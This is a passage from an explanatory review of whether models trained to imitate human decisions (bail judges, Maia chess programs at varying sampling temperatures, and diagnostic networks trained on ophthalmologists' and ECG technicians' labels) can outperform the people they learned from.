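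They report that the predicted judge again produced better outcomes than the actual judges, but give no figure. The national data don't show which judge decided each case, which rules out the leniency comparison. Any result from these data therefore depends on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released. The replication makes it less likely that the finding is peculiar to New York, but it is weaker evidence than the New York comparison.

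According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan later applied a different test to the New York records and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This reanalysis provides a check on the method but no evidence from another court, and it measures judges' errors rather than the accuracy of a model that imitates them.

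### Judges may have other aims

A judge can release a risky defendant without making a mistake, because the judge may care more about violence than about missed court dates, or may want to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black defendants. A model that considers only missed court dates could therefore do better than the judge at reducing them but worse at achieving the judge's overall goals. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem "omitted payoff bias".

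They first reply that defendants who are likely to miss court are also more likely to be arrested again. Of the 1 per cent of released defendants whom the model ranked as most likely to miss court, 62.7 per cent were arrested again before their case ended, compared with about 26 per cent of all released defendants. Releasing the same number of people, but choosing them by their predicted risk of missing court, would also lower new arrests by 11 per cent and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13 per cent. A model trained on those three crimes instead could reduce arrests for them by 57 per cent, still with slightly fewer missed court dates than under the judges.

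In the simulation, using the model would slightly raise the share of people in jail who are Black or Hispanic, from 88.9 per cent under the judges to 90.1 per cent, although the model had no access to race. If the numbers of Black and Hispanic detainees were held to the judges' level, missed court dates would still fall by 24.6 per cent, almost as much as without this limit. If the release rate had to be the same for every racial group, the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population would fall to 82.0 per cent, the same as their share of all defendants, and missed court dates would still fall by 23.0 per cent.

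Judges might also consider a defendant's job or family, which the records don't contain, but the evidence on this is indirect. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions of risk. Their decisions agreed with the guidelines more often than those of the other eight. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their own aims would have ignored the guidelines. But a judge may follow official advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright studied bail in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations attached to risk predictions changed but the predictions did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50 per cent. Albright suggests this was because a mistake harms a judge less when the decision agreed with official advice. If the Philadelphia judges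 behaved in the same way, their compliance is poor evidence that they had been making mistakes.

These replies all concern the outcome-trained model, whereas the predicted judge copies decisions and so takes on whatever aims regularly shape them. If judges tend to be strict with people charged with violence, it will be too. It misses only the aims that depend on facts outside the file. A judge who releases a mother because nobody else can look after her children may knowingly accept a higher risk that she misses court, and the comparison will count her release as an error. New York law did not allow this trade-off, so missed court dates are a reasonable measure for bail. They would be a poor measure for sentencing, where judges also weigh deserved punishment, deterrence and remorse.

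### Facts outside the file

The leniency comparison avoids guessing about jailed defendants, but it has another weakness because both models choose extra people to jail only from those whom lenient judges released. If those judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous people from facts outside the file, they would already have jailed those people, and the models would get credit for the judges' skill.

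If lenient judges were better at using private information, the people they released should be safer than people with similar files whom other judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and used it to predict the risk of those released by each stricter fifth. The predictions would have been too low if the lenient judges had this skill, but they closely matched what happened at every level of risk. The researchers also followed individual judges whose release rates differed between courthouses and periods. After adjusting for the recorded facts, a release rate 10 points higher went with a change of about 0.1 points in missed court dates, which was indistinguishable from zero.

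The larger re-ranking simulation is more likely to be biased by the judges' private information, because the model releases people whom judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore calculated a deliberately pessimistic case. At each level of predicted risk, they assumed that the model was right about only as many people as the most lenient judges would release, and that everyone else would miss court. This shrank the reduction in missed court dates from 24.7 to 14.4 per cent, and the possible reduction in the jail rate from 42 to 18.5 per cent. Some gain remains because most of the original gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and whose outcomes are known.

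This is good evidence that the outcome-trained model's advantage is not an artefact of missing data. The paper doesn't repeat the pessimistic calculation for the predicted judge, so the evidence for its advantage comes mainly from the leniency comparison. Judges' private information may also help in some cases and hurt in others, and these effects could cancel out in the averages that the checks examine.

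### A ranking is not a tested policy

Kleinberg and colleagues compared records and didn't give either model to a working judge. Their simulations assume that judges would always follow the ranking. In practice judges could override it, and the result would depend on whether they knew when to do so. According to the paper, only pilot experiments can establish the effect on real courts.

Concerns about jail capacity and change over time are weaker. The gains barely changed when the researchers required the model to match the city's release rate in every three-month period, and then each borough's. They tested this because a judge may release risky people when the jail is full that week, while a model that ranks five years of cases together faces no such limit. The gains also did not fade over time. A model trained on cases from 2008 to 2012 did at least as well on cases from early 2013 as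 the main model had done on its own test data.

The predicted judge's score is the probability of jail under existing practice, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed risk of missing court. A court could use the score to rank defendants, but would still have to decide how many to jail. The comparison with judges used the number the judges had jailed. In Kentucky, the recommendation attached to a prediction changed judges' decisions even though the prediction stayed the same, so a court's choice of cut-off could matter as much as the model's ranking.

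## Can a chess program that only imitates players beat them?

Programs that learned only to predict people's moves have outplayed beginners and below-average players, but their advantage fades as the players they copy get stronger. Chess shows this more clearly than bail does because every game has a known result, so there are no selective labels, and because ratings put players and programs on one scale.

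### How predicting moves becomes a vote

A move-predicting network takes in a position and gives every possible move a score, called a logit. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns the scores into probabilities. As with the bail models, the training penalty is −log(*p*), where *p* is here the probability the network gave to the move a person played.

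Suppose that in one position 40 per cent of players find the right move, 30 per cent make one blunder and 30 per cent make another. A network that predicts exactly these shares has an average penalty of 1.089. A network that gives the right move 50 per cent and each blunder 25 per cent has a higher penalty, 1.109. Training therefore pushes the network towards the true shares, including those of the blunders.

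The vast majority of positions in real games occur only once, according to CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind the Maia programs. Few occur often enough to show directly what share of players would choose each move, so the network has to estimate those shares from similar positions.

The program can pick a move by sampling from these probabilities, which in the example gives the right move 40 per cent of the time. It can also divide every logit by a sampling temperature before it samples. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09 before rescaling, and the right move's probability after rescaling is 47 per cent.

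| Temperature | Right move | Each blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.1% | 26.5% |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 5.1% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the program always plays the most likely move, as if the players had voted. The winning move needs more votes than any other single move, but not a majority, although researchers often call this a majority vote. In this example, 60 per cent of the players blunder, but the correct move still wins because their votes are split between two different blunders.

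The vote can also favour a mistake. If 40 per cent of players chose the same blunder and only 30 per cent chose the right move, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would cut the program's chance of playing the right move from 30 to 5 per cent. Voting removes mistakes that players scatter over many moves, but when the most popular move is itself a mistake, the program plays it almost every time.

### Maia and its committee

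The Maia programs, released in 2020, always play the move they predict a human is most likely to make. Each of the nine was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* gives the average Lichess rating at the time as 1525, with 5 per cent of players below 1000. The researchers adapted the network of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, and trained it on human games instead. They also removed Leela's search through possible future moves, because searching made the programs 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves. At their best, the Maia programs predicted 51 to 53 per cent of human moves, compared with 46 per cent for the best version of Leela and 41 per cent for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine.

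Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia program plays better than the players it learned from. They compare playing Maia 1100, the program for the lowest rating band, to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Such a committee would keep the many mistakes that most of its members make. CSSLab argues that if weaker players mixed good moves with random blunders, nobody could predict the blunders. Yet even when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position that Anderson and colleagues show, the programs predict that players rated below about 1500 will make a tempting but wrong pawn move, so the programs for the lower rating bands would play it too.

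Three of the programs play on Lichess as bots, so their ratings there can be used to check the claim that each one is stronger than its band. The table shows their ratings from May and June 2024, taken from the Lichess profile pages *Maia Chess 1100*, *Maia Chess 1500* and *Maia Chess 1900*. Lichess rates each speed of play separately. Each player typically has three to eight minutes for the whole game in blitz, and eight to fifteen in rapid.

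| Program | Players it learned from | Blitz rating | Rapid rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1459 | 1513 |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1498 | 1662 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1644 | 1782 |

The Maia bots on Lichess don't all outplay the people they learned from. In both blitz and rapid, Maia 1100 was rated far above the range of players it was trained on. Maia 1500 was above its range in rapid but not in blitz, and Maia 1900 was below its range in both. Maia 1900's Lichess blitz rating was still only 1686 in April 2026, more than 200 points below the weakest players it learned from.

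The bots' ratings are also much closer together than the players'. Under the usual rating formula, someone with an 800-point lead should take about 99 per cent of the points. Maia 1900's blitz lead over Maia 1100 was 185 points, which corresponds to about 74 per cent. These ratings are a rough guide because they come from open play, in which people choose whether to challenge a bot and can try the same trick on it again.

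In a more controlled comparison, *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 gave three of the networks 20,552 chess puzzles. Maia 1100 found the first move about as often as a solver rated 1411 would, Maia 1500 as often as one rated 1434, and Maia 1900 as often as one rated 1435. When only complete solutions counted, the ratings were 1336, 1362 and 1363. Training on much stronger players therefore made almost no difference to how well the networks solved tactical problems. Puzzle ratings are on a different scale from game ratings, so these results can't show whether any network beat the players it imitated.

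One likely reason is that stronger players calculate further ahead, while Maia chooses a move without examining any continuations. A network can learn which moves calculation tends to produce without being able to do the calculation itself in a new position. Imitation would then remove scattered mistakes through voting, which helps most when the players are weak, but it would also add mistakes that the players would not have made, because the copying is imperfect. These added mistakes hurt most when the players are strong. jk_182 notes that letting the networks search would improve their play but make them less like people.

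### Changing only the temperature

Maia's ratings combine the effects of voting and imperfect copying. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of voting by varying only the sampling temperature of each trained network, between 0.001 and 1.5. The programs trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 reached their ratings of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, where a program almost always plays its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, neither program outperformed the strongest players it was trained on. The third program, trained on players rated below 1500, did not outperform its strongest players at any temperature tested.

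The researchers rated their programs by having them play against three levels of Stockfish, which was allowed a tenth of a second per move. To rate the levels, they first had Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against the same three Maia bots, which gave ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each program then played 100 games against each level. The programs never played against humans, including the people they had learned from, and any error in the Maia bots' ratings would carry over to the programs' ratings.

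In the test, a program lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, even though it played without access to the board position. At a temperature of 0.001, the five attempts are practically identical, so a program could lose the game because its first choice was illegal.

The vote is over characters rather than whole moves, because the program writes each move one character at a time. Suppose 40 per cent of players move a knight, written with an N, and 30 per cent make each of two queen moves, written with a Q. The knight move is the most popular, but Q is the more likely first letter, at 60 per cent, so a program that always wrote the most likely character would move the queen. The vote in these experiments therefore only approximates the one in the theory.

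### Why sampling at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player

Take one position and let *r*(*y*) be the reward for move *y*, such as the resulting chance of winning. Let *fᵢ*(*y*) be the probability that player *i* chooses that move. If *k* players contribute equally to the data for every position, a network with unlimited data learns the average of their probabilities:

*f̄*(*y*) = [*f*₁(*y*) + … + *fₖ*(*y*)] / *k*

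A program that samples from *f̄* has an expected reward equal to the sum of *r*(*y*)·*f̄*(*y*) over all moves. Substituting the formula for *f̄* shows that this is the average of the *k* players' expected rewards. If three players have expected rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the program's is 0.6. The same holds when the rewards are averaged over many positions, so the program's average reward can't be higher than the best player's.

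Lowering the temperature breaks this link, because the program's choices are no longer an average of the players' choices. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program beats its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always playing the most likely move would beat that demonstrator. The outcome then depends on how often the most likely move is right, and they describe two situations in which it always is.

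In the first case, a single player has random lapses. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and one is best. The player picks a move at random 60 per cent of the time and otherwise plays the best one. The best move then has a probability of 42 per cent and every other move has 2 per cent, so the vote removes all the mistakes. In the second case, five players each understand a different type of position and guess in the others, so only one of them knows the answer in any given position. The best move still gets about 23 per cent of the choices, and every other move gets less than 3 per cent.

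The proof for temperature 1 holds only if every player is equally represented in every type of position. Cunningham's radiologists label only scans in their own fields, so they don't meet this condition, and a model that copies them exactly can still outperform each of them.

The proof also covers only single decisions, but a game is a series of them. Suppose winning requires both a good opening and a good endgame. If one player always gets only the opening right and another only the endgame, neither ever wins. A program that copied one of them at random at each stage would win a quarter of its games, even at a temperature of 1. However, a network that reads the whole game, as Zhang and colleagues' networks do, could recognise from the opening which player it was copying. If it then copied that player's endgame too, it would never win.

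The paper's formula for temperature divides the probabilities by the temperature before raising *e* to the power of the results, whereas programs normally divide the logits. In the example with shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the paper's formula would give the right move 36 per cent at a temperature of 1, 38 per cent at 0.5 and 58 per cent at 0.1. Both formulas approach 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero, so the theorem about low temperatures holds either way. The experiments probably used the normal formula, since the paper describes a temperature of 1 as leaving the original distribution unchanged, which its written formula doesn't do.

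### A few decisive positions

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games between the program trained on players rated below 1000 and the weakest level of Stockfish. The program played at a temperature of 0.001 and made about 38 moves per game. For each of its positions, the researchers drew 100 alternative moves from the same network at a temperature of 1, then used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each alternative and after the move actually played.

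Lowering the temperature raised the program's average estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent. The program chose Stockfish's top move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent, so it made fewer mistakes but still did not play very well.

The gain was uneven, exceeding 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the program improves mainly by avoiding serious mistakes at critical moments. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every rook move except one loses a lot of material. The program sometimes chose a losing move at a temperature of 1, but its choices converged on the saving move as the temperature fell. This fits the idea of a vote, since a player who knows roughly what to do can lose a game through one lapse, and different players lapse in different positions.

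### Why did the third program fail?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games of players rated below 1500 lack the necessary variety. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. Voting could then lift play from 1000 to about 1500 by removing the random mistakes, but players rated 1500 would make fewer such mistakes for it to remove.

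They tested this by measuring how widely players' choices were spread in common positions. Their measure is the entropy of the choices, −Σ *p*·log₂(*p*), divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of legal moves. It is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when all legal moves are equally popular. If players split 40, 30 and 30 per cent among three of 30 legal moves, it is 0.32. The average was highest for players rated below 1000, lower for those below 1300 and lowest for those below 1500, as expected from the explanation.

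This supports the explanation only weakly. The researchers could measure the spread only in positions with more than 100 recorded choices, which excludes most of the middlegame, where many games are decided. More importantly, the measure does not reflect whether the most popular move is right. Its value is 0.32 whether the 40 per cent share belongs to the best move or to a blunder, but a vote succeeds only in the first case. The third program may have failed because the mistakes stronger players still make are more often shared.

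The researchers also built an artificial test in which variety does help. Five simulated experts sorted data into ten categories, each using a slightly different distortion of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But the distortions were independent by design, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when experts share mistakes.

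The networks themselves may also have reached a limit. The first two programs ended up about equally strong, even though one had learned from better players, and all three networks were the same size and played without search. A network can still play well without search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on moves that Leela had chosen using search. Without searching, the network reached a rating of 2374, on a scale that isn't directly comparable with Lichess. (Its design is unrelated to the ChessFormer programs of Zhang and colleagues.) Training a larger network on the same games by players below 1500 would show whether the limit lay in the data or in the network.

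### Newer models and the clock

Later versions of Maia predict people's moves more accurately. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is a single network whose inputs are both players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it. It predicted 57.1 per cent of moves in a test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 51.6 per cent for the original programs. Monroe and colleagues judge Maia-3 by how many moves it predicts, not by how well it plays, so we can't tell from the improvement whether Maia-3 beats the players it imitates, and a network that gets better at predicting blunders could even become a weaker player.

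In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) directly measured the quality of play in positions where people were short of time. They trained two nearly identical networks with 23 million parameters. One received the remaining time on both clocks, the time limits for the game and the time spent on recent moves, while the other received none of this. Both then chose moves at a temperature of 1, so neither gained from the majority-vote effect of favoring the most likely moves.

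Stockfish measures the loss from a move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when more than half their time remained, and 136 when less than 5 per cent remained. The network without a clock was weaker than people when they had plenty of time, but stronger by 14.9 centipawns per move when they were nearly out of time. The network with a clock stayed close to the human level throughout.

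The difference also appeared in blunders. With less than 5 per cent of their time left, people blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves. The network without a clock blundered on 9.5 per cent and the network with one on 11.4 per cent. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the second network false clock readings that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0 per cent.

The first network could beat hurried players even without a vote. Suppose players find the right move 60 per cent of the time when calm and 20 per cent when rushed, and half of them are rushed. A network that isn't given the clock times learns the average, 40 per cent, and always plays at that level. It beats the rushed players but loses to the calm ones. Its overall accuracy is the same as the players' average, so this doesn't contradict the theorem about temperature 1.

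Leaving out a fact can therefore make an imitation model better than people in some situations. Players use the chess clock to decide how quickly to move, but for a network that is not under time pressure, the clock mostly predicts when people will make mistakes. The network that received this information copied those mistakes more closely. In bail, by contrast, the concern was that judges might know something useful that the file omits.

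Time pressure may also explain part of Maia's advantage over weaker players. Its training data excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds left, but the players' ratings include games they lost in a rush. Some of Maia 1100's extra strength may therefore come from learning from less hurried moves, and not from the vote. Maia 1500's Lichess ratings fit this idea, since it was rated 1657 in bullet, where players have only a minute or two, and 1498 in blitz. But ratings at different speeds come from different groups of games, so the gap of about 160 points doesn't measure how much the bot gains when its opponents are rushed.

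## Do diagnostic models trained on doctors' labels outperform doctors?

Networks trained on doctors' labels now reproduce an expert panel's diagnosis about as well as individual doctors do, and in some studies better. Their advantage is clearest in heart rhythm and sleep, while in diabetic eye disease they and doctors are more evenly matched. Medicine allows stricter tests than bail records do because several doctors can read the same image, but it has no final result to check against, as chess does. The models are usually judged against the opinions of other doctors, which can be wrong.

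Many medical networks are trained on outcomes and are not imitation models. A mammogram network, for example, is outcome-trained if each label records whether a biopsy found cancer or whether the woman developed cancer within five years. It can then beat radiologists for the same reason that the outcome-trained bail model beat judges. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) similarly distinguish labels that depend on human interpretation from "hard" outcomes such as death.

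Some labels come from a doctor's judgment of evidence that is not in the image. Pathologists interpret biopsies, and they disagree with each other too, but they examine tissue that the radiologist never saw. A network trained on biopsy results can therefore learn a link between the picture and the disease that no radiologist taught it. The source of the label also matters for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had graders infer it from fatty deposits visible in a photograph, although a proper diagnosis takes stereoscopic images or a cross-sectional scan. A network trained on those grades imitates the graders, which it would not do if it were trained on results from the scans.

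### How doctors' opinions become a label

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. Screening clinics photograph the back of the eye, and a grader assigns one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Researchers call an image "referable" if it shows moderate or worse retinopathy or signs of macular oedema, because patients with either need closer follow-up. The choice between mild and moderate can depend on whether a tiny red dot is a microaneurysm (a bulge in a vessel) or a haemorrhage.

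Doctors often disagree about such details. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that two doctors gave an image the same grade only 55.4 per cent of the time. Doctors who graded an image twice gave it the same grade 70.7 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from individual doctors being inconsistent. Doctors agree more often on whether to refer a patient. In the larger of Gulshan and colleagues' two test sets, pairs of ophthalmologists agreed on about 96 per cent of images, but most of those eyes were healthy. When a majority of the eight ophthalmologists called an image referable, all eight agreed only 19.6 per cent of the time.

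The easiest label to get is one reader's opinion. Researchers can also take the majority view of three or more readers, or ask a senior doctor to settle a disagreement between two. The most laborious method is adjudication, in which readers grade every case alone and then discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. For *The Potential of Ensemble‐Based Automated Sleep Staging on Single‐Channel EEG Signal* (2026), technologists from two sleep centres scored the recordings without seeing each other's work, then reviewed every mismatch together.

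Doctors can reach different labels by voting than by discussing a case. If seven doctors each have an independent 70 per cent chance of spotting a lesion, a majority will spot it 87 per cent of the time. If the lesion is fainter and each doctor has only a 30 per cent chance, a majority will spot it 13 per cent of the time, but at least one doctor will spot it 92 per cent of the time. In a discussion, a doctor who spots it can point it out to the others.

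Krause and colleagues measured this difference with three retina specialists and 1,813 photographs. After discussion, the specialists changed the grade their vote had given to 113 images, raising 97 and lowering 16. The vote had missed 25 of the 210 cases that they judged moderate or worse after discussion. Some changes corrected oversights, but others came about because the specialists began with different ideas of where one grade ends and the next begins, and agreed on more precise definitions as they talked.

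### How a network recovers the panel's view

As in chess, a network learns from similar cases what share of people would give each answer, so each training image may need only one label. If a program refers a patient whenever it predicts that more than half of the doctors would, it follows the majority of all the doctors it learned from, including those who would never have seen that patient.

The threshold can be lower than 50 per cent. If only 30 per cent of doctors would notice a faint lesion, a majority vote will usually miss it, but a program that refers every patient it predicts more than 20 per cent of doctors would flag will catch it. It will also refer more healthy people. An imitation model can therefore find disease that most of the doctors who labelled its training data would overlook, as long as enough of them notice it for the model to learn from their labels.

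Guan and colleagues tested how much labelling error a network can tolerate, using handwritten digits whose true values they knew. They trained a small network on 50,000 images, and it misread 1.01 per cent of new digits when all the training labels were correct. When they replaced half the labels with randomly chosen wrong digits, the error rose only to 2.29 per cent, and with 80 per cent of the labels wrong, it rose to 8.23 per cent. Even then, the right answer was the most common label, as with scattered blunders in chess. An image of a 3 had a 20 per cent chance of being labelled 3, compared with about 9 per cent for each wrong digit.

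A model still needs many more noisy labels than correct ones, because each noisy label carries less information. Guan and colleagues measured this with mutual information, the amount a label reduces uncertainty about the true digit. A correct label carries 2.3 units, and a label that is right 20 per cent of the time carries 0.044, so 60,000 of the noisy labels should be worth about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

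The errors in the digit experiment were random, but doctors' errors often have a common cause. Krause and colleagues had a retina specialist examine 193 images on which the majority of three ophthalmologists disagreed with the adjudicating panel. The ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm in about a third of the images. In another fifth, the majority and the panel disagreed over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the camera lens. The same dust mark appears in many photographs, so if most graders mistake it for a lesion, a network will learn to make the same mistake.

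### Diabetic eye disease

Gulshan and colleagues trained their network on 128,175 photographs from US screening clinics and three Indian eye hospitals. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and final-year trainees labeled the photographs, and each photograph received three to seven grades. The number of images per grader ranged from 20 to 62,508, so a few people had much more influence on the network than the rest.

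The researchers tested the network on 9,963 images from the US clinics and 1,748 from three French hospitals that had supplied no training images. Eight ophthalmologists graded the US set and seven the French set, and their majority decision was the reference standard. Given one referable and one non-referable image, the network ranked the referable one higher about 99 per cent of the time in both sets. At the higher of two thresholds, it found 90.3 per cent of the referable US images and cleared 98.1 per cent of the non-referable ones. At the lower threshold, the figures were 97.5 and 93.4 per cent. Results for the French images were similar, with 87.0 and 98.5 per cent at the higher threshold.

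This is strong evidence that a network can learn a panel's view, but it doesn't establish that the network is better than ophthalmologists, and Gulshan and colleagues don't claim that it is. Each ophthalmologist in the comparison had a vote in the reference standard, which favours them, but some had also labelled training images, which favours the network. Gulshan and colleagues warn that the network may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss, since a majority vote would label those images healthy.

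Krause and colleagues addressed that last problem by using adjudicated labels as the reference standard. They trained a new network on about 1.67 million images, most of which had grades only from the screening programme's own graders. The table compares the network with three ophthalmologists and with the three retina specialists before their discussion. Sensitivity is the share of moderate or worse cases that a reader finds, and specificity is the share of other cases that the reader clears. Weighted kappa measures agreement over all five grades and penalises larger disagreements more heavily. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

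| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Ophthalmologists, majority | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.87 |
| Retina specialists, individually | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% | 0.80–0.91 |
| Retina specialists, majority | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Network | 97.1% | 92.3% | 0.84 |

The network found 204 of the 210 cases, while a majority vote of the ophthalmologists found 176. But the network also raised 123 false alarms, compared with 31 for the ophthalmologists, because the researchers had chosen thresholds that would miss few cases. A doctor who referred patients more readily would also find more disease. When Krause and colleagues compared the network with individual doctors across the whole range of thresholds, they judged the network about equal to the doctors.

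On weighted kappa, the network matched the best ophthalmologist and slightly beat the average of the three (0.82). It met the weak standard for this group but not the medium one, because their majority vote scored 0.87. The cautious thresholds probably lowered its kappa, since it graded too severely in 53 of the 56 cases where it disagreed with the panel by two or more grades. The retina specialists' scores are harder to interpret because the same three people later set the reference standard.

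### What changes when labels are combined differently

Gulshan and colleagues also trained networks with fewer grades per image and found that extra grades brought no clear gain. This makes sense if the network can average different doctors' grades across similar images. Performance improved with more training images, up to about 60,000.

The number of grades per image had a much larger effect on the images used to measure performance. With fewer grades for each of these images, the same network appeared to perform worse. A perfect network would score only 90 per cent if the reference standard were a single doctor who misgraded a tenth of the images. Gulshan and colleagues concluded that extra grading effort should go into the data used for evaluation.

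Averaging opinions throws away the information about who gave them. Suppose one doctor consistently grades borderline images as moderate and another grades them as mild. If the network isn't given the graders' identities, these habits look like noise. Guan and colleagues therefore gave one network a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, plus one for all the others combined. For a new photograph, the network averages the 31 predicted opinions, including those of doctors who never saw it.

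They then learned how much weight to give each doctor's predicted grades. For each training image, the program combined its predictions for the doctors who had not graded that image, and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the grades from the doctors who had. This gives more weight to doctors whose predicted grades help predict their colleagues' grades, and less to those who merely duplicate others.

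All the networks in the next table learned from the same 126,522 images. Guan and colleagues tested them on 3,547 other images, using labels that three retina specialists had agreed on through discussion. They removed from the training data all grades by doctors who also graded the test images, so that the networks would not learn to imitate those doctors in particular.

| How the network used the doctors' labels | Error over five grades | Error on moderate or worse | Specificity at 97% sensitivity |
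|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the opinions on each image | 23.83% | 9.92% | 79.60% |
| One label per image, adjusted for doctors' estimated reliability | 23.74% | 10.12% | 79.97% |
| Separate predictions, averaged equally | 21.86% | 9.75% | 81.81% |
| Separate predictions, with an added model of labelling errors | 22.76% | 10.24% | 83.61% |
| Separate predictions, one learned weight per doctor | 20.58% | 9.07% | 82.69% |
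| Separate predictions, weights that vary by image | 20.63% | 9.12% | 82.46% |

Modelling each doctor's labelling habits and learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced the error over five grades by 3.25 percentage points, or about 115 of the 3,547 images. Estimating each doctor's reliability first and then merging the opinions into one label hardly helped. Letting the weights vary by image gave no further gain, perhaps because the doctors' strengths were too similar. The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. The version with an added model of labelling errors had the best specificity at 97 per cent sensitivity, but the worst error rate on the simpler question of whether disease was moderate or worse.

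Training on all five grades also reduced errors. A network trained only to detect whether disease was moderate or worse got this wrong for 11.27 per cent of images, compared with 9.92 per cent for one trained on the full scale. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the full scale distinguishes borderline cases from obvious ones.

Guan and colleagues did not compare these networks with individual doctors, so their results show which method of combining labels is best but not whether any network outperforms the doctors who labelled its training data. The weights also depend on how well doctors predict one another's grades, so if only one doctor recognises a rare sign, the method cannot identify that doctor as right.

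Adjudication is too slow for millions of images. Krause and colleagues used it for 3,737 images, equal to 0.22 per cent of their training set. They used these images only to choose settings such as image resolution and network design, and credit them with a substantial improvement in performance. Judged against the adjudicated labels, the old network had a 94.2 per cent chance of ranking a moderate or worse case above a milder one, and the new network had a 98.6 per cent chance. But the new network also had sharper images, about 13 times as much data and a different design. Higher resolution alone brought the old network to 96.0 per cent. Krause and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical network without the adjudicated images, so their results can't show how much of the gain those images produced. They leave training on adjudicated labels to future work.

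### Heart rhythm

The strongest early claim of superiority over doctors comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *Cardiologist-level arrhythmia detection and classification in ambulatory electrocardiograms*, Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 91,232 recordings from 53,549 patients who had worn a patch monitor. For each 30-second recording, a single certified technician marked where each rhythm began and ended. The network learned to recognise ten abnormal rhythms, normal rhythm and noise.

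The researchers tested it on recordings from 328 other patients. Nine heart specialists formed three committees of three, and each committee discussed a third of the recordings and agreed on labels for them. The six specialists who were not on a recording's committee then labelled it individually. This comparison is cleaner than the ones for eye disease because no specialist was scored against labels they had helped to set.

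Hannun and colleagues scored the network and the cardiologists with F1, which combines the share of diagnoses that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is high only when both are high. The network averaged 0.837 and the cardiologists 0.780. When the researchers set the network's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the average cardiologist, it found more true cases of every rhythm. These results meet the weak standard, but they don't show that the network beat the best cardiologist or the cardiologists' combined vote.

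The study by Hannun and colleagues also doesn't show that the network outperformed the technicians it learned from, because it doesn't report how they would have scored against the committees. The technicians specialised in reading ECGs and followed detailed instructions on how to mark changes of rhythm. They may have been better at this task than the average cardiologist, in which case a network that copied them fairly closely could outperform cardiologists without removing much of the noise in the technicians' labels.

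*Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the network, trained on 64,121 recordings. It outscored the average cardiologist at identifying which rhythms were present in 13 of 14 categories, with the largest lead on complete heart block (0.852 to the cardiologists' 0.685). The exception was ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, on which the network scored 0.694 and the cardiologists 0.769.

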